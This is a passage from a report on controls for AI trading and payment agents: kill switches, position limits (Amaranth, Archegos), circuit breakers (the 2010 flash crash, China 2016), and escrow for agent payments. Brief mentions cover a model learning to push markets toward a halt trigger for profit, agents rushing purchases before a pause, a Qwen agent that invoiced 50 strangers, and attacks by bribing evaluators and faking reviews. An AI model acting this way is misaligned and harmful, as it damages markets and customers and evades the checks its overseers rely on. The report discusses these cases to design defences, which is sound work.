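People hesitate to shut a system down because false alarms do harm too. SMARS handled at least 1% of all US share trading, so disconnecting it would have interrupted orders from real customers. But waiting was far more expensive. At a loss of $10.2 million a minute, even a one-in-ten chance that the fault was serious gave each minute of delay an expected cost of about $1 million. A firm can do this calculation in advance and write down the loss or number of orders at which the system must stop, so that staff on duty don't have to find the cause before they act. In a trial with one agent and no outside customers, an unnecessary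 stop loses little more than some data, so the organiser can set the limit low.

### Current guidance on AI in trading

ESMA's February 2026 briefing does not bind firms, but it shows how European supervisors are likely to read RTS 6, which does not mention AI. ESMA notes that some firms now use generative AI and other machine learning to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often without a person in between. It wants firms to set their pre-trade checks with the full range of possible signals in mind, including those from systems that can give different answers to the same input. Language models can do this, so limits based only on what an agent did in testing could be too loose for what it does next.

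To prevent the fault that ruined Knight, the briefing also recommends that firms check the running total of child orders against the parent order, so that a loop cannot keep buying after the order is complete. The same check would catch an agent that splits a large purchase into many small ones, provided the software can identify them as parts of the same purchase.

ESMA treats retraining a machine-learning component as a material change that may require new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change. This is awkward for firms that rent a model from an AI developer, since the developer may update it on its own schedule. ESMA holds trading firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others, and expects firms to be able to suspend those algorithms without the supplier's consent. These rules still apply when a person approves each order, if software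 chose the price, quantity or timing.

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's regulator, the FCA, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Some introduced new algorithms with small pilot trades in the real market, which they studied closely before expanding, much as in a capped trial. Many also ran checks on an internal server that every order had to pass through before leaving the firm. Knight had no checks at that point. But at some of the firms reviewed, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls.

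FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The law firm Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), says that autonomous agents may need new forms of supervision, such as tracking what they do and restricting which systems they can reach. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* that Hong Kong's securities regulator plans guidance on AI agents that keeps people accountable throughout.

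The Bank of England is considering kill switches specifically for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile. A kill switch at one firm would be a weak defence against these risks.

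## Amaranth: position limits and moving to another market

A position limit caps a trader's total holding, however many orders built it, whereas an order check applies to one trade at a time. In 2006 an exchange tried to limit the holdings of Amaranth Advisors, a US hedge fund, and the fund avoided the restriction by moving them to another market. Most of the following details about the fund come from *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations for which staff analysed millions of trades.

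### What position limits are for

A futures contract sets a price today for something to be delivered in a later month. The buyer is "long" and gains if the price rises, and the seller is "short". On the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), one natural gas contract covers about ten million cubic feet, so a one-cent move in the quoted price changes its value by $100.

US law directs the CFTC, the derivatives regulator, to limit speculators' positions to prevent "sudden or unreasonable fluctuations" in prices. The limits are meant to protect the rest of the market, and any protection for the trader is incidental. The danger is greatest just before a contract expires, when someone who holds claims on more gas than sellers can deliver could largely dictate the price. At the time of the Amaranth case, CFTC regulations therefore capped positions in a contract's final month at a quarter of the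 estimated deliverable supply. Businesses that use futures to offset a risk they already have, such as a utility that must buy gas for the winter, can apply for an exemption.

NYMEX had a firm limit of 1,000 gas contracts, but only in the last three days of trading. Before then, it used an "accountability level" of 12,000 contracts. A trader could exceed this level, but the exchange could then ask questions and order a reduction.

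### How to count a position

The size of a position depends on whether the exchange adds long and short contracts together or subtracts one from the other. At the end of July 2006, Amaranth was long about 169,000 contracts for delivery in December, January and March, and short about 182,000 for September, October and April. Its gross position in those six months was about 351,000 contracts, but its net position, the difference between the two sides, was only about 13,000.

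Netting makes sense when the two sides cancel out, as a purchase and a sale of March gas do. But March and April gas can have very different prices, because March is the end of the heating season. A trader who is long 60,000 March contracts and short 60,000 April contracts has a net position of zero, yet loses $600 million if the gap between the two prices narrows by $1. NYMEX dealt with this partly by applying its 12,000 level to each month separately as well as to all months combined.

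The exchange also had to decide which instruments to count. On 4 August 2006, Amaranth held 51% of all outstanding NYMEX futures for September. When the exchange included options and swaps, converted into an equivalent number of futures, Amaranth's share was 18%.

For positions split among several accounts, the CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) generally requires a person to add together:

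- every account whose trading that person controls;
- every account in which that person owns 10% or more;
- the positions of anyone with whom that person has an express or implied agreement to act together.

A trader with a 10% stake in an account must count all of the account's positions toward their own limit, although there are exemptions, for instance for limited partners in some pooled funds. CME Group's *Position Limits* applies the same ownership and control tests to accountability levels, so they also determine when an exchange starts asking about a trader's positions.

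### NYMEX's order and the move to ICE

Amaranth managed about $8 billion. At its peak, it held around 100,000 gas contracts for a single month, equal to 5% of the gas the United States uses in a year. At times it held 40% of the outstanding NYMEX gas contracts for the whole winter.

NYMEX knew that Amaranth was large. It sent the fund warning letters in March and May 2006 for breaking the limit on expiring contracts, and it reviewed the fund's positions almost every month. But it repeatedly let the fund exceed the accountability levels, and in June an official recommended raising them to 40,000 contracts.

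Those reviews covered only part of what Amaranth held. The fund also traded on the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), an electronic market whose gas swaps paid out according to NYMEX's own final price. Traders used the two products interchangeably. A law passed in 2000, partly at the request of the energy company Enron, had exempted electronic energy exchanges from most CFTC oversight, so ICE had no position limits. NYMEX had no routine access to ICE's records. The Senate subcommittee later put the two sets of figures together for 24 July, the date of one NYMEX review:

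| Delivery month | Position on NYMEX | Position on ICE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | −54,074 | −16,879 | −70,953 |
| October 2006 | +24,136 | −21,881 | +2,255 |
| January 2007 | +48,692 | +25,605 | +74,297 |
| March 2007 | +32,549 | +2,459 | +35,008 |

(A minus sign marks a short position.) NYMEX could not see almost a quarter of Amaranth's September position. In October, Amaranth appeared to NYMEX to be long 24,000 contracts, although its positions on the two markets nearly cancelled out. Partial information can therefore make an exchange too strict as well as too lenient.

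On 8 August NYMEX told Amaranth to cut its September position. The fund first moved much of it into October. Between 7 and 9 August its September short on NYMEX fell by about 30,000 contracts, while its October short rose by about 25,000. When the exchange objected, Amaranth's compliance officer replied that the fund was "almost net-flat insofar as risk". NYMEX ordered Amaranth to cut its October position too, and by 11 August the exchange was satisfied with the September position.

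Meanwhile Amaranth was building the same positions on ICE. By 29 August, the last day of trading in the September contract, its total short position for that month had reached 104,707 contracts, almost 50% larger than in late July. The fund's head gas trader, Brian Hunter, had written in April that a nice thing about ICE was that "there are no expiration limits".

### The collapse

On the morning of 29 August, NYMEX asked Amaranth not to place large trades in the final half hour, when the exchange calculates the closing price. Amaranth complied and stopped trading on both markets at around 1:15 p.m. Another hedge fund, Centaurus, kept buying, and the September price rose by about 60 cents in the last hour. A rise of that size costs the holder of a short position of nearly 105,000 contracts about $630 million. Amaranth lost nearly $600 million on its gas holdings that day.

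The next day Amaranth had to provide another $944 million in margin, the collateral that covers possible losses. By 8 September its total margin requirement exceeded $3 billion, and it no longer had the money to support prices by buying more. The gap between March and April prices fell from $2.49 in late August to 58 cents by 21 September. That drop would mean a loss of about $1.15 billion on 60,000 pairs of contracts. On 20 September Amaranth sold its energy positions to JPMorgan Chase, the bank that cleared its trades, and to the hedge fund Citadel.

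The subcommittee found that the gas positions had lost more than $2 billion in value by mid-September. *Amaranth Lessons Thus Far* (2013) reports that the fund had lost $6.6 billion by the end of the month, after selling its energy positions.

Other people lost money too. A public gas authority in Georgia had bought part of its winter supply in advance, and said that high prices that summer cost its customers $18 million. The subcommittee's staff disagreed about how much of this Amaranth caused. The majority staff blamed the fund for most of the unusual gap between winter and summer prices. The minority staff thought Amaranth might sometimes have been following the market, and that prices might have fallen in September because no major hurricane had arrived.

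NYMEX's order also probably would not have saved the fund, even if it had covered ICE. The exchange told Amaranth to reduce its September and October positions, but not the large bets on winter and spring prices that lost so much in September. NYMEX had enough information to act on those bets by the end of May, when its own records showed that Amaranth held up to 40% of the contracts in several delivery months. A limit covering both markets would probably have reduced the loss on 29 August and the margin call that followed. To prevent the collapse, NYMEX would also have had to set limits for the later months and stop raising them.

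### Archegos and its banks

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, collapsed in March 2021. It had spread its positions among several banks from the start, so unlike Amaranth, it did not need to move them to avoid a limit.

Archegos mainly used total return swaps. The bank typically buys the shares and passes on any gain to the client, who pays the bank a fee and covers any loss. The client puts up only a fraction of the shares' price, and its name does not appear as a shareholder. According to BTW Media, each bank could see the swaps on its own books but did not automatically see what Archegos held elsewhere, and it depended on Archegos for information about the total. BloombergQuint's *Leveraged Blowout* reports that Hwang built a $10 billion position in the media company Viacom this way.

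To see why the total matters, suppose five banks each hold $2 billion of one company's shares for the same client. Each bank is within its own limit and has collected enough collateral to cover the 10% loss it expects if it has to sell its shares over a few days. But if the client defaults, all five banks have to sell, and the market must absorb $10 billion of shares. The price may then fall by far more than 10%, leaving the banks with too little collateral to cover their losses.

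When Archegos could not meet its margin calls, its banks lost more than $10 billion, according to Fox Business' *Archegos hit tops $10B after UBS, Nomura losses*. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Morgan Stanley $911 million. UBS, Nomura and Mitsubishi UFJ also lost money. At a meeting on the crisis, Credit Suisse representatives suggested waiting to see whether the shares recovered. Fortune's *Here's how much big banks have lost so far* (2021) reports that bank executives afterwards unanimously called for more transparency from firms like Archegos. A jury later convicted Hwang, who was sentenced to 18 years in prison.

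### When a position limit binds

A position limit caps a trader's total position only if whoever enforces it can see every account, venue and instrument the trader can use to build that position. If each of k venues separately allows L contracts, the trader can hold k × L in total, and if any venue has no limit, the total is unlimited.

The enforcer also needs the power to order a reduction in holdings. The CFTC could not have ordered Amaranth to reduce its holdings on ICE, even if it had obtained the fund's ICE records and found the combined position excessive. Another trader made this point on 29 August. When Hunter predicted an official inquiry into that day's price jump, the trader answered "until they monitor swaps no big deal".

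Moving to another market is less of a problem when an agent can only buy with the cash in a funded balance, because the balance caps its purchases wherever it trades. A position limit has to apply across markets, because traders can take on the same risk in many of them with little money down.

### What regulators changed

NYMEX made the first change. From February 2007, it required traders who wanted an exemption from its limit on expiring contracts to disclose their large positions on other exchanges. Only two applicants did so in the first few months, and the policy did not apply to accountability levels.

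Federal limits on gas took much longer. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required the CFTC to set limits on more commodities. According to the National Law Review, a court set aside most of the CFTC's first attempt in 2012. The CFTC adopted the final version in October 2020, and traders had to comply from January 2022, or from January 2023 for swaps.

The rule covers 25 commodity futures, the contracts linked to them and "economically equivalent swaps", according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Adopts Final Rule for Position Limits* (2020). A trader can therefore no longer avoid the limits just by replacing a future with a matching swap. Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives* gives the final-month limits for gas as 2,000 contracts that end in physical delivery and 8,000 that settle in cash. Amaranth's September position, by then mostly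 in cash-settled swaps, was about 13 times the cash-settled limit.

But the federal limits on gas apply only in that final month. The exchanges still set the rules for earlier months, so they would again have set the rules for Amaranth's bets on the following winter and spring. Americans for Financial Reform (2020) objects that the rule hands key decisions to private companies. Dan Berkovitz, a CFTC commissioner who had worked on the Amaranth investigation as a Senate lawyer, voted against the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Limits on Energy Derivatives* makes the opposite criticism, that the CFTC had little evidence that oil and gas needed federal limits.

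A tighter rule could also move trading somewhere even harder to observe. The Senate's minority staff supported oversight of ICE but warned that it could push traders into private deals arranged by telephone.

The commodity limits do not cover share positions like those of Archegos. The near-collapse of Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, raised the same questions in July 2026. The fund had borrowed money to bet on AI companies. Its assets had peaked at $45 billion, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. When AI shares fell, the fund's banks demanded more margin, and it had to sell most of its listed shares to Citadel, which had bought part of Amaranth's book 20 years earlier. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) report in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that the regulator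 then demanded information from major banks about the fund's trading. Dina (2026), in *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money*, names the banks as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America.

A newsletter by bitfinance, *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader*, says the fund had four main lenders and each saw only its own share. If so, the banks had not fixed the problem that Archegos exposed, but the newsletter is a weak source for what the banks knew. *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* (Wood, 2026) provides better evidence that the gap remains. It reports that data-sharing rules still hamper regulators' attempts to deal with threats in government bond markets.

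### Counting one owner's agents together

The aggregation rule counts positions by who owns or controls them, so it should not matter whether a person or an AI agent places the orders. If the limit is 1,000 contracts and an owner runs five agents with 300 each, the owner holds 1,500 and is over the limit, even though each agent is under it. The ownership test avoids an argument about whether the owner or the agent controls the trading. The positions of two agents with different owners would be combined only if there were an agreement to act together, and using the same model probably isn't one.

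The exchange can calculate this sum only if it can reliably link each agent to its owner. A broker that checks a customer's identity can supply the link for accounts on its own books, but not for the customer's accounts at other brokers or for cryptocurrency wallets, which anyone can create in any number without giving a name. The link is harder to maintain when agents open accounts or create sub-agents. An agent with access to several markets might also move a position from one to another, as Amaranth did.

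Asking owners to declare their agents would help only with honest owners. The CFTC (2009) alleged that Amaranth made false statements when NYMEX questioned it about its trading in April 2006. Brokers and wallet providers could instead record each agent's owner before the agent starts trading, under an identifier that stays the same across markets. Without a regulator's help, the organiser of a small trial can list every account, set one limit on their combined total and block the agents from opening new accounts.

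## The 2010 flash crash: circuit breakers

A position limit applies to each owner separately, so it cannot stop a fall in which thousands of owners sell at once. A circuit breaker can interrupt such a fall by pausing trading for everyone. US exchanges already had one on 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes, but the fall did not trigger it. Much of the present US circuit-breaker system was a response to that crash.

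### Thirty-six minutes in May

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the joint report by the SEC and CFTC. The company used an algorithm designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, partly handled by people, had taken the company more than five hours.

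High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The algorithm responded to the extra volume by selling faster. With a target of 9% of volume, a jump from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 raises its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no new buyer has appeared.

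By 2:45 p.m. the outstanding orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then rose. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), prices fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. The fund's algorithm kept selling for the first few minutes of the recovery.

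A five-second pause is too short for most people to react but long enough for trading programs to send new orders. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of such pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening. The timing on 6 May supports this recommendation, but that day is a single case, and prices had fallen so far that buyers might have returned without a pause.

The pause also did little for individual shares, some of which kept falling. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had set their systems to stop trading automatically when prices moved too far. Each stop protected its own firm, but together the stops removed most of the buyers. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. If thousands of owners gave their trading agents the same loss limit, the agents could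 likewise all withdraw at once.

### Halts for the whole market

The exchanges introduced the first market-wide breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. They set the triggers in index points, so as share prices rose, each trigger represented a smaller percentage fall. According to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and their advisers, the original 250-point trigger represented a 12% fall. The exchanges raised it to 350 points in early 1997, but when a drop of that size stopped the market for the first time that October, it was a fall of only 4.5%. Most people in the industry thought that was too sensitive, so in 1998 the exchanges switched to triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%.

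In the flash crash the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. The exchanges lowered the triggers in 2012 and based them on the S&P 500:

| Fall from the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
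| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, the triggers today are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

### Price bands for single shares

A share can also crash while the rest of the market is calm. Under the LULD Plan (short for "limit up/limit down"), which the exchanges began phasing in during 2013, each share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes:

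band = average price ± (average price × percentage)

For most large companies the percentage is 5%. If the average is $40, the share can trade between $38 and $42. Suppose the lowest asking price drops to $38. If buyers have not taken, or sellers withdrawn, all the shares offered at that price within 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five. For most smaller companies the percentage is 10%, so the band would be $36 to $44.

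The band moves with the average, so it limits how fast a price can fall but not how far. If a share loses 1% a minute and trades evenly, the reference price stays no more than about 3.5% above the current price. The share can therefore fall by about a quarter in half an hour without reaching the bottom of its band. An owner who wants to limit an agent's total loss needs a separate stop based on the starting balance.

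Moise and Flaherty, economists at the SEC, studied the first phases of the scheme in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (2017). After a pause, prices tended to return to the band that had applied before it, which suggests that many pauses were triggered by a brief shortage of buyers or sellers rather than a real change in the company's value. But the number of cancelled trades, which they used as a proxy for obvious errors, was no lower than under the simpler system that the bands replaced.

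### March 2020 and August 2015

The market-wide halts got their first real test when the pandemic reached the United States. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and each time the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. All the shares in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and the MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm.

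That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Three of the four halts came within the first six minutes of trading, one of them after a single second. Prices are normally most erratic just after the opening, so some of the calm would probably have come without a halt. The index also fell further after every halt, and on 16 March it closed down 12%. MIT Sloan reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked whether the market needed such frequent pauses during "a major fundamental shock". A pause can give buyers time to return when they have withdrawn, as in 2010, but it does not remove bad news that is driving prices down.

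Trading in the related futures also continued briefly after each halt, because CME staff stopped it manually after hearing about the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

On 24 August 2015 the price bands did more visible damage. Fears about the world economy set off heavy selling at the opening, and the bands triggered 1,278 trading halts that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that trading in one fund was halted 11 times.

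Traders value such a fund using the prices of the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had not opened or were themselves paused, so market makers, the firms that quote prices to both buyers and sellers, could not value the funds properly or offset the risk of buying them. One financial adviser had set orders to sell his clients' funds if they dropped 15%, but the orders went through at losses of around 30%.

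Of three funds that track the S&P 500, two had no halts, and the gap between their buying and selling prices widened to about six times normal. The third had two halts, and between those halts its gap exceeded 250 times normal. The halts may have made trading in that fund worse, or trading may already have been bad enough to cause them.

The bands apply to rising as well as falling prices, and Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60% of the halts came while prices were climbing back from their lows. In the New York Stock Exchange's own review, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) found that the pauses slowed the selling but also kept prices from recovering quickly. Some market makers told them they had wanted to buy more but held back, partly because they feared a market-wide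 halt.

No such halt came, because the circuit breaker relied on the official index, which was out of date. The index used prices from each share's home exchange, and five minutes after the opening, only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed on the New York exchange had started trading there. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. It therefore showed a fall of 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking it had dropped 7.8%, according to the SEC research note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

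### China's rule and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in its main index of large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both triggers tripped on the first day. They tripped again on 7 January, after less than 15 minutes of trading, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to steady prices and delayed the market's adjustment to new information.

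The usual explanation is the magnet effect. Suppose an investor needs cash this afternoon and the index is down 6%. If the decline reaches 7%, the investor cannot sell until tomorrow, at a price nobody knows, so it makes sense to sell now. Other investors reason the same way, and their sales push the decline to 7%, so the breaker helps cause the halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine how investors behave when a circuit breaker could halt trading. Investors in the model trade to share risk. Even without panic, they start adjusting their holdings before a halt because they know they won't be able to during it. As the price nears the trigger, it swings more widely and trading surges, which makes the price more likely to reach that level than it would be, given the same news, in a market with no breaker. An earlier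 version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), also found that the breaker tends to lower share prices.

The exchanges dispute that the magnet effect matters at the American thresholds. The MWCB Working Group notes that after each halt in March 2020 the index kept falling past 7% but stopped short of 13%, so neither level seemed to attract it. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. But the effect takes time to develop, and on three of the four days the market reached 7% within minutes of opening, after heavy selling overnight. The market approached the trigger gradually only on 18 March, in the middle of the day, and a single case is weak evidence.

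The gap between the triggers probably explains part of the difference between the two countries. When Chinese trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day. The American gap between the first halt and the one that closes the market is 13 percentage points. The United States had a similar problem to China's in October 1997, when the triggers were 350 and 550 index points. The market reopened after the first halt and hit the second trigger within 24 minutes. In a later review, the exchanges thought the narrow gap might have added to the selling.

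Triggering halts based on price volatility instead of a fixed price could also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, finds that this weakens the magnet effect.

AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect. An agent can read the exchange's rulebook, calculate how close the index is to a halt, and sell within seconds. Every other agent running on the same model can do the same. Nobody seems to have measured this.

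### Crypto exchanges on 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency trades around the clock on many exchanges, and no circuit breaker covers all of them. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded above $120,000 that day, fell below $105,000 within hours. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced liquidations in 24 hours, affecting over 1.6 million traders.

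When prices fell, these exchanges forced liquidations, and each one pushed prices closer to the level that would trigger the next. The US futures market in 2010 instead paused trading automatically for five seconds when there was a sudden lack of buyers.

Some exchanges also ran short of traders willing to take over the failed positions, so they forcibly closed profitable positions on the other side, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. This can hurt even a careful agent that has hedged its holdings. Suppose it owns $1,000 of ether and holds a $1,000 short position as protection. If ether falls 20%, the gain on the short should offset the loss on the ether. But if the exchange closes the short when the price is down 10%, the agent is unprotected for the rest of the fall and loses about $100.

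Hyperliquid was one of the exchanges with the most liquidations on 10 October. Eight days later, Nof1 opened its Alpha Arena contest there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a bitcoin position with 20x leverage in the contest, and a day like 10 October would quickly have wiped it out.

A circuit breaker on one crypto exchange might not have helped much. Prices would have kept falling elsewhere, and customers of the paused exchange could not have closed their positions. Trading halts for US shares work better because all the stock and options exchanges stop together. Until crypto exchanges do the same, a trial's organiser has to provide the protection, most simply by not letting the agent borrow.

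In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised regulators and exchanges to review whether their circuit breakers and margin rules suit AI traders. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that AI models could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. For example, an agent that had bet on falling prices might gain from pushing a weak market down to the published trigger for a halt, and a longer pause would not remove that incentive.

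### A circuit breaker for a service

A company that runs 200 shopping agents can have the same problem. A faulty update or a widely copied prompt injection may affect all the agents at once, even while each stays within its own cap. The company has no share index to watch, so a breaker for the whole service would track some other measure across the agents and pause all new purchases when that measure becomes abnormal.

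| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending per hour | Agents that suddenly buy far more than usual | Wrong purchases at a normal pace |
| Share of payments refused | Agents that keep trying forbidden transfers | Fraud that satisfies the rules |
| Share of purchases refunded | Wrong or unwanted goods | Anything customers have not noticed yet |
| Messages to new recipients | Mass emails and uninvited invoices | A single damaging message |

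Spending and refused payments show up immediately. Refunds may take days, so a breaker based only on refunds would rely on outdated data, like the stale index of August 2015. The last measure would have caught Bottleneck Labs' Qwen agent, which sent invoices to 50 strangers while spending very little.

To set a threshold, the company has to weigh false alarms against missed faults. Suppose its agents make 5,000 purchases a day and customers normally return 2% of them. The company checks refunds in batches of 100 purchases and pauses the service if a batch has eight or more refunds. A healthy service would trip this breaker by chance in about one batch in 1,000, or once every three weeks. If a fault raised the refund rate to 10%, about four batches in five would trip it. A threshold of five would catch the fault more reliably, but it would stop a healthy service two or three times a day.

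The threshold should be a rate rather than a fixed number, or it will go out of date as the service grows, like the 350-point trigger of 1997. A data feed that stops updating should trip the breaker too. It also makes sense to hide the current reading from the agents, since an agent told to finish its shopping might rush its purchases through before a pause.

During the halt on 18 March 2020, most of the exchanges run by Cboe still let traders cancel their orders. A service should likewise keep cancellations and refunds open while it blocks new purchases. If 200 agents all resume at once after an hour's wait, their backlog could trip the spending measure again within minutes, so it would be better to restart a few first and check their purchases before letting the others continue.

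## Escrow, deposits and insurance for agents' payments

Pausing an agent stops new purchases but doesn't recover money it has already sent. Escrow holds a payment until the seller delivers the work, while deposits and insurance provide compensation after something goes wrong.

### One job in escrow

Suppose a shopkeeper's agent hires another company's agent to translate a catalogue for $100 by Friday. If the shopkeeper pays first, the translator may deliver nothing. If the translator delivers first, the shopkeeper may not pay. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for escrow on Ethereum and similar networks, sets out these steps:

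1. The client, here the shopkeeper's agent, creates a job that names the translator, a deadline and an evaluator who will judge the work.
2. Once the two sides agree on the price, the client pays $100 into a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money.
3. The translator delivers the catalogue and records a reference to it in the contract.
4. If the evaluator approves the work, the contract pays the translator, minus any fees. If the evaluator rejects it, the contract returns the $100 to the client.
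5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a full refund.

The translator can see the money before starting, and the client cannot withdraw it while the work is under way. If the translator never delivers, the client loses only time.

Both sides now depend on the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and the standard provides no way to appeal. It also lets the client act as evaluator, so a client could take the translation, do nothing until the deadline and collect the refund. The client also gets both the translation and the refund if an independent evaluator fails to respond, so the deadline protects clients better than sellers.

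### Mistaken and corrupt judges

A seller can bribe the evaluator, secretly be the evaluator, or register many evaluators under different names to raise the chance that a client picks one of them. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists all three attacks.

Honest judges can also disagree. In the developers' forum for *ERC-8183*, one participant reports asking Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek to judge the same delivery. Two approved it, and the third found the evidence insufficient. The resulting score of 0.667 was below the developer's threshold, so the software rejected the work. If the threshold had been slightly lower, the seller would have received the full payment.

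Another participant in the same forum proposes that evaluators put up a stake, which they lose if they judge badly, and that software assign them to jobs partly at random. The stake has to exceed what an evaluator could gain by cheating on all its open jobs at once. An evaluator with a $500 stake and 50 open jobs worth $100 each could approve worthless work from accomplices, release $5,000 and lose only the $500.

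Crapis and colleagues suggest using either stakes or reputation scores for valuable jobs. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of a public registry where clients rate agents, found that reputation is currently a poor safeguard. On the Base network, a fake review cost a median of $0.0027, and about 91% of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. One review with an extreme value could drop an agent's score from 99.9, the average of 1,552 ratings, to zero.

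The same study gives some evidence that agents' clients use escrow. Of 669 reviews on Base that included proof of payment through x402, Coinbase's payment system for agents, 668 pointed to payments into one shared escrow contract. This count excludes reviews without such proof, and the data don't show how often evaluators refused payment or made mistakes.

For some jobs, a program can replace the judge. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agency's agent must attach a mathematical proof to its actions, and software checks the proof against the contract. Once the trip is booked and the visa is granted, the agency's agent can collect the fee without the family's approval. If the authorities refuse the visa or the deadline passes, the software refunds the family.

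A proof covers only the conditions the parties wrote down, and it relies on accurate information about the booking and visa. It cannot show that the hotel is pleasant. For the catalogue, a program could check that every product has an entry but not that the translation reads well. The shopkeeper could release $60 after the automatic check and the other $40 after a person has read a sample, so only $40 would depend on a subjective judgement.

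### Reversible payments

Payments in digital dollars are normally final, which suits a one-cent data request over x402 better than a $300 hotel room. The payment company Circle has therefore designed an escrow with a lock-up period and an arbiter who can order refunds.

In 2025 Coinbase and the e-commerce company Shopify introduced a system that works more like a card payment. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) explains that the buyer's money goes into a temporary hold, and an operator releases it to the seller when the seller delivers. The operator can cancel the hold, and the buyer can reclaim the money once the hold expires, even if the operator has disappeared. After the seller receives the money, the operator can still arrange a refund for a limited period. x402's maintainers added a specification for such payments in May 2026 (A1igator, 2026, *Add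 authCapture scheme specification*).

The operator is the weak point here. If it releases the money before the hotel confirms the room, the buyer has to rely on a refund, and the seller's account may be empty by then.

Timing can cause a loss even when everyone is honest. If the hold expires at noon and the hotel confirms at 11:59, the buyer might reclaim the $300 before the payment goes through, and still have the room. Mohammadkhani and two colleagues would therefore require the hotel to confirm early enough for the blockchain to process the payment before the hold expires. All three work for XDC AI, which would operate the system, and have not yet published test results.

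Escrow can also handle services whose final price is unknown. Fortytwo's *x402escrow overview* describes a scheme in which the client locks up money in advance, the service takes only what the job cost, and the rest returns automatically. This still requires someone to measure the usage honestly.

### Margin calls and default funds

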